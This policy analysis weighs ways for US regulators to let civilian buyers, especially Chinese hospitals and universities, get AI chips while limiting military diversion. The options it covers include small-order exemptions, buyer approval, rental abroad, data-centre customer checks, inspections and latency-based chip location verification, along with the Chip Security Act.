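BIS could let each Chinese buyer import a small amount of computing power each year without a licence, as the AI Diffusion Rule would have done for buyers in third countries. With an allowance of 500,000 TPP, a university could buy 31 H100s, enough for most published academic work on language processing. At 40% of full speed, those chips would take about 25 years to pretrain DeepSeek V4-Pro, so the allowance would be of little use to a company trying to match the leading American models.

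An honest buyer would only have to state its name, owners and earlier purchases. But the exception would also cover many military projects. The PLA laboratory wanted sixteen H100s, about half the allowance. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) warn in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that some of the most worrying uses, such as developing weapons of mass destruction, may not need unusually large amounts of computing power.

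One organisation could also get around a small-order exception by ordering under many names. Assembling 10,000 H100s would take 323 buyers, each using its full allowance. WireScreen counted 374 firms behind the military transactions it studied, some with a single employee, so finding enough willing buyers might not be difficult. The exception would need a check on who owns each buyer.

### Exempting civilian uses

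The November rule already exempts one use, commercial recommender systems, from its limit on rented computing. BIS could also exempt medical imaging or flood forecasting. The buyer would declare what the chips were for. An auditor would compare the declaration with the buyer's ordinary business and question any mismatch, such as a small biology laboratory ordering thousands of chips.

This check places little burden on an honest user, but Avellar and Grunewald rate its effectiveness as low because a front company can have a plausible line of business. The buyer can also use the chips for something else after the check.

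Cloud operators can get more direct evidence from power use and network traffic. Ansari (2026) reports in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy in tests where nobody was trying to disguise the work. Even that accuracy would cause many false alarms. Suppose an operator runs 1,000 jobs, of which ten are forbidden AI training, and the software is right 95% of the time about both kinds. It would flag nine or ten of the forbidden jobs and about 50 permitted ones, so roughly five out of six flagged jobs would be permitted.

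The software also can't distinguish civilian AI training from military AI training. It separates AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, but both the tumour model and the ship detector require AI training. To tell them apart, an auditor would need to see the data or the code. A hospital would have to show an outsider its patients' scans, and a company would have to reveal its trade secrets.

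An operator can measure how much computing a customer does without seeing either. It multiplies the chips' peak speed by their average utilisation, the running time and the number of chips. For a hospital that rents eight H100s for 30 days and keeps them 40% busy,

990 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 2.59 million seconds × 8 ≈ 8.2 × 10²¹ operations

which is less than a thousandth of what DeepSeek V4-Pro's pretraining took. An auditor could conclude that the hospital had not trained a frontier model, but not that its model was medical.

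### Approving buyers in advance

BIS could check an organisation once and then let it buy chips without a new application each time, as it does for certain companies in the United Arab Emirates. Until November 2026 it also offered foreign data centres an approved status that required them to keep inventory logs and report twice a year. Holland & Knight report that the remote-access rule abolished both this status and the small-order exception, two ways of sparing ordinary buyers.

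An applicant would have to document its owners, directors, data-centre addresses and intended uses, and certify that it does no military work. A large public hospital could probably do this easily. Ongoing reporting would be harder for a start-up with ten employees, so a scheme like this tends to favour big companies.

Approval can also go out of date. Alibaba, Baidu and BYD joined the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies after BIS had approved chip sales to them. An approved buyer might resell its chips, and BIS has little ability to track the chips inside China. Resale also weakens a blacklist that leaves everyone else free to buy. Northwestern Polytechnical was on the Entity List for 25 years and still got H200s through a local supplier.

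### Renting in place of selling

A foreign data centre that rents out its chips can close a customer's account when something looks wrong. Renting is also affordable for many civilian users. One supplier to the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences listed H800s at 10 yuan (about $1.50) per chip-hour, according to The Straits Times. Shenzhen University paid about 257,000 yuan each for three H100s. At those prices, a university would have to run a chip continuously for nearly three years before buying became cheaper, even with free electricity.

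But those suppliers are Chinese, and American officials can't make them close an account. In one case WireScreen found, the PLA's logistics force signed a deal worth about $2.8 million to rent computing time from a commercial provider in China. The hardware stays in a civilian data centre and the military sends its work there, so customs officers have no shipment to stop.

Renting therefore gives the United States control only if the operator is outside China and depends on American suppliers. That arrangement would suit a flood-forecasting institute but not a hospital that Chinese law prevents from sending patient records abroad. Cutting off access also doesn't recover a finished model. A customer who trains a small military model in a week may have downloaded it before anyone becomes suspicious.

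The remote-access rule already sets its licence threshold well above small civilian rentals. Eight H100s have a TPP of about 127,000, roughly 1% of the 12 million at which a data centre needs a licence. But BIS hasn't said whether it adds together the rentals of separate Chinese customers, so a cautious operator may turn away a hospital to stay under the limit. BIS could fix this by not counting customers below a certain size.

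### Customer checks by data centres

The value of renting depends on whether the operator knows its customers, and the remote-access rule already requires checks on who owns them. An operator would collect a customer's registration and ownership records, compare the names with American blacklists and look for hidden links in company registers. Software can do much of the searching, though it will miss owners who aren't in its databases. Avellar and Grunewald rate thorough checks of this kind as moderately effective and not invasive.

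Data-centre operators can easily identify a large tenant like ByteDance if it leases a whole building. In Johor, Chinese technology giants lease about 65% of data-centre capacity, according to an S&P Global report cited by The Korea Times. Customer checks matter more for small and unfamiliar companies, which are also the least able to handle long questionnaires.

A customer can also spread its work across several operators, so each sees only a small account. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that operators share warning signs, as banks do to detect fraud. Ansari describes a lighter method: each operator adds up a customer's chip-hours, without looking at data or code, and issues a warning as the total nears a set limit. A hospital using eight chips would never come near a limit meant for frontier developers.

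### Physical inspection

Inspectors can visit a data centre, compare serial numbers with export records, examine the labels for tampering and check that the machines work. They can check a random sample instead of every chip. If a company has secretly sold 200 of its 2,000 chips, a random sample of 30 has about a 96% chance of including at least one of the missing chips.

Avellar and Grunewald rate such visits as highly effective but invasive. They suggest that independent auditors do some of the work because BIS has too few officers to make the visits routine, but the United States has no system for accrediting such auditors. Inspection by live video is cheaper but less reliable.

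Inspectors could also ask an owner to send a particular chip to a nearby American embassy within 24 to 48 hours. This would be a small burden on a large data centre, which already replaces faulty chips. Operators of one American fleet of 1,056 chips replaced about 0.45% a year. A laboratory with a single eight-chip server would lose an eighth of its computing power, or more if its software needs all eight chips, but BIS could lend it a replacement.

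All these methods check that the chips are where they should be, so a server in Johor that Alibaba uses remotely would pass every one of them.

### How location verification works

A chip can also help prove its own location. Modern AI chips contain a secret cryptographic key, a long number unique to each chip. In *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Transformer describes a method that combines this key with trusted "landmark servers", whose locations are known:

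1. A landmark server sends the chip a message containing a new random number and starts a timer.
2. The chip signs the message with its secret key and sends it back.
3. The server stops the timer and checks the signature, which only that chip could have produced.
4. The server converts the delay into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 km there and back:

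(10 ÷ 2) × 200 = 1,000 km

so the chip is within 1,000 km of the server. It is usually much closer, because cables don't run in straight lines and the equipment adds delay.

Suppose the server is in Singapore. A reply within 10 milliseconds could come from Johor or Jakarta but not from Hong Kong, which is about 2,600 km away, because a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. Replies to several servers narrow the area further. The method is less useful near a border. Hanoi is roughly 150 km from China, so a server there could rule out a chip in China only if the reply arrived within about 1.5 milliseconds.

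A slow reply proves much less than a fast one. A delay of 40 milliseconds could mean that the chip is 4,000 km away, or that it is nearby on a congested network. BIS would have to treat slow replies as a reason to check again, or it would accuse honest owners of smuggling.

The method works only once a chip is installed and connected, so it can't track a server in a lorry or a warehouse. In the New York case, prosecutors say the servers never went into use in South-east Asia. Those servers would not have replied to the landmark servers, and the replicas could not have signed the messages. If there had been a register of chips and a deadline for switching them on, the lack of replies would have been a warning sign.

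Location verification also can't show who is using a chip or for what. Even a reply within one millisecond only places the chip within a 100 km radius, which isn't precise enough to distinguish a hospital in Shanghai from a military laboratory across the city. Location verification is therefore much better for stopping chips from reaching China than for sorting civilian from military users there.

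Avellar and Grunewald judge the method to be highly effective and not invasive, though they don't base this on tests, and they acknowledge that a determined smuggler could defeat it. Developers have tried an early version on H100s. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of less than $1 million to develop the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the servers. The upper figure is about 0.01% of Nvidia's quarterly revenue.

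### Nvidia's software and the Chip Security Act

Nvidia confirmed in December 2025 that it had built optional location-verification software for its customers. Reuters reported that the company opposed a bill to make such checks compulsory. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the mechanisms the bill would require "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026).

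That objection became harder to defend on 30 November 2026, when Nvidia said it would require its "neocloud" customers (newer companies specialising in AI computing) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips for US government audits. If Nvidia can do this for neoclouds, the basic method is feasible. It may still be hard to extend to every exported chip, including those in small laboratories with poor connections.

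The Chip Security Act was introduced in May 2025 with support from both parties. Its original text gave the Commerce Department 180 days from enactment to require location verification on controlled AI chips before export, according to TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*. Chipmakers would also have to report credible information about chip diversion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill unanimously in March 2026.

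The Act isn't law yet, but its chances improved sharply in early December 2026. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that House and Senate negotiators agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, and that the last senator whose approval they needed gave it on 3 December. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. Eastland says the Act would require either location tracking or inventory monitoring. Inventory monitoring might suit a small laboratory that can count its chips more easily than it can keep them online.

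The same bill is due to include the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. It would also include the Match Act, which covers chipmaking tools. In November the administration was discussing the three measures with lawmakers but had not endorsed them, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). The White House could still have sought changes in the final negotiations. In 2025 it backed Nvidia's successful campaign to remove an earlier chip measure from the defence bill.

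In the Townhall article, a former congressman warns that new mandates could drive buyers away from American chips. In 1998 he voted to put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles, and foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites without American parts. The comparison is somewhat persuasive over the long term, but Huawei currently can't meet demand even in China, so a Malaysian university that dislikes tracking has few other places to buy a comparable chip.

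### Back doors and privacy

In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in its H20 chip, meaning hidden ways for an outsider to track or disable it. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors.

A location check can work without being able to read data or switch off a chip. But a hospital in Beijing can't easily confirm what else the chip's software does, so it has to trust Nvidia and, indirectly, the US government. If the United States required location checks for civilian sales, the Chinese government might discourage purchases, as it did with the H20, leaving Chinese hospitals no better off.

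Hoefer (2025) argues in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* that tracking could reveal sensitive sites to attackers, and that lawful companies would bear the cost while smugglers adapted. He also points out that knowing a chip's location is of little use without knowing who uses it.

His concern about sensitive sites applies more to beacons or satellite positioning than to delay measurements, which show only that a chip is somewhere within a wide circle. The register of chips would be a greater risk to privacy, because listing every chip's owner and address would show how much computing power each hospital, company and ministry has. Foreign governments may not want the US government to hold that information. BIS could reduce the risk by having an independent body keep the register and report only suspicious cases.

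### Comparing and combining the options

| Option | Burden on an honest civilian user | Route it helps to close | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exempting small orders | Very low | Large purchases, which would still need a licence | Small military projects and orders under several names |
| Exempting civilian uses | Low for a declaration, high if auditors see the data | Purchases for openly military work | The user can change what the chips do |
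| Approving buyers in advance | Moderate, and heavier for small organisations | Purchases by unknown intermediaries | Resale or later military work |
| Renting in place of selling | Low for occasional users, high for those who can't send data abroad | Shipment of chips into China | The customer keeps the finished model |
| Customer checks by data centres | Low to moderate | Renting through front companies | Well-hidden owners and customers with several providers |
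| Physical inspection | High | Diversion of chips from approved sites | Too few inspectors, and no evidence of use |
| Location verification | Low | Smuggling through third countries | Remote use, uninstalled chips and buyers inside China |

In third countries, registration, location checks and inspections could together replace much of the present licensing. BIS could let a Malaysian university import 64 H100s without waiting for a decision if the university registered the chips, connected them by a set date and allowed location checks. An inspector would visit only if the chips stopped replying to the checks or replied too slowly. This would block smuggling more directly than a licence does, because a licence is based mainly on what the buyer says before the chips arrive.

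To spare civilian users inside China, BIS would have to accept some leakage. Suppose it let 1,000 Chinese hospitals and universities rent eight H100s each from data centres abroad. The 8,000 chips would add less than 0.2% to China's estimated 4.6 million H100-equivalents, so they would barely affect the race to build frontier models. But if a tenth of the users secretly worked for the military, they would have 800 H100s, fifty times as many as the PLA laboratory requested in May 2025.

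Whether that risk is acceptable depends on what the controls are for. If their purpose is to slow China's largest models, BIS could exempt small civilian users and barely weaken the controls. If the purpose is to deny the PLA even a few servers, every exemption does some harm, though perhaps not much, since military-linked buyers can already get small numbers of chips from resellers in China.
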